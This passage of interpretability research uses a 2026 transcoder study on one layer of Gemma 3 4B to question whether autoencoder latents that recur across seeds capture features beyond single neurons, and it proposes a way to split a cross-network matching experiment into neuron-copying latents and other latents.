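The argument depends on autoencoders finding features that can't be seen in individual neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives a reason to check this. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, most of the latents that recurred across transcoders trained from different seeds corresponded to single neurons. Even a transcoder with a million latents had only about 22,000 that recurred, which is close to the layer's neuron count of 20,480 (counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately).

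This result concerns one network, and a transcoder may be especially likely to copy neurons because it is trained to imitate the layer they belong to. But if autoencoders on MLP activations did the same, keeping only the latents that recur would mostly select copies of neurons. Those latents could not match across networks any better than the neurons they copy, so the gain that Bricken and colleagues found would have to come from the other latents. A repeat of their experiment could test the two groups separately. If superposition hides shared features, latents that do not copy any neuron should still have close matches in the other network, and more of these latents should have such matches than in a pair of untrained networks.
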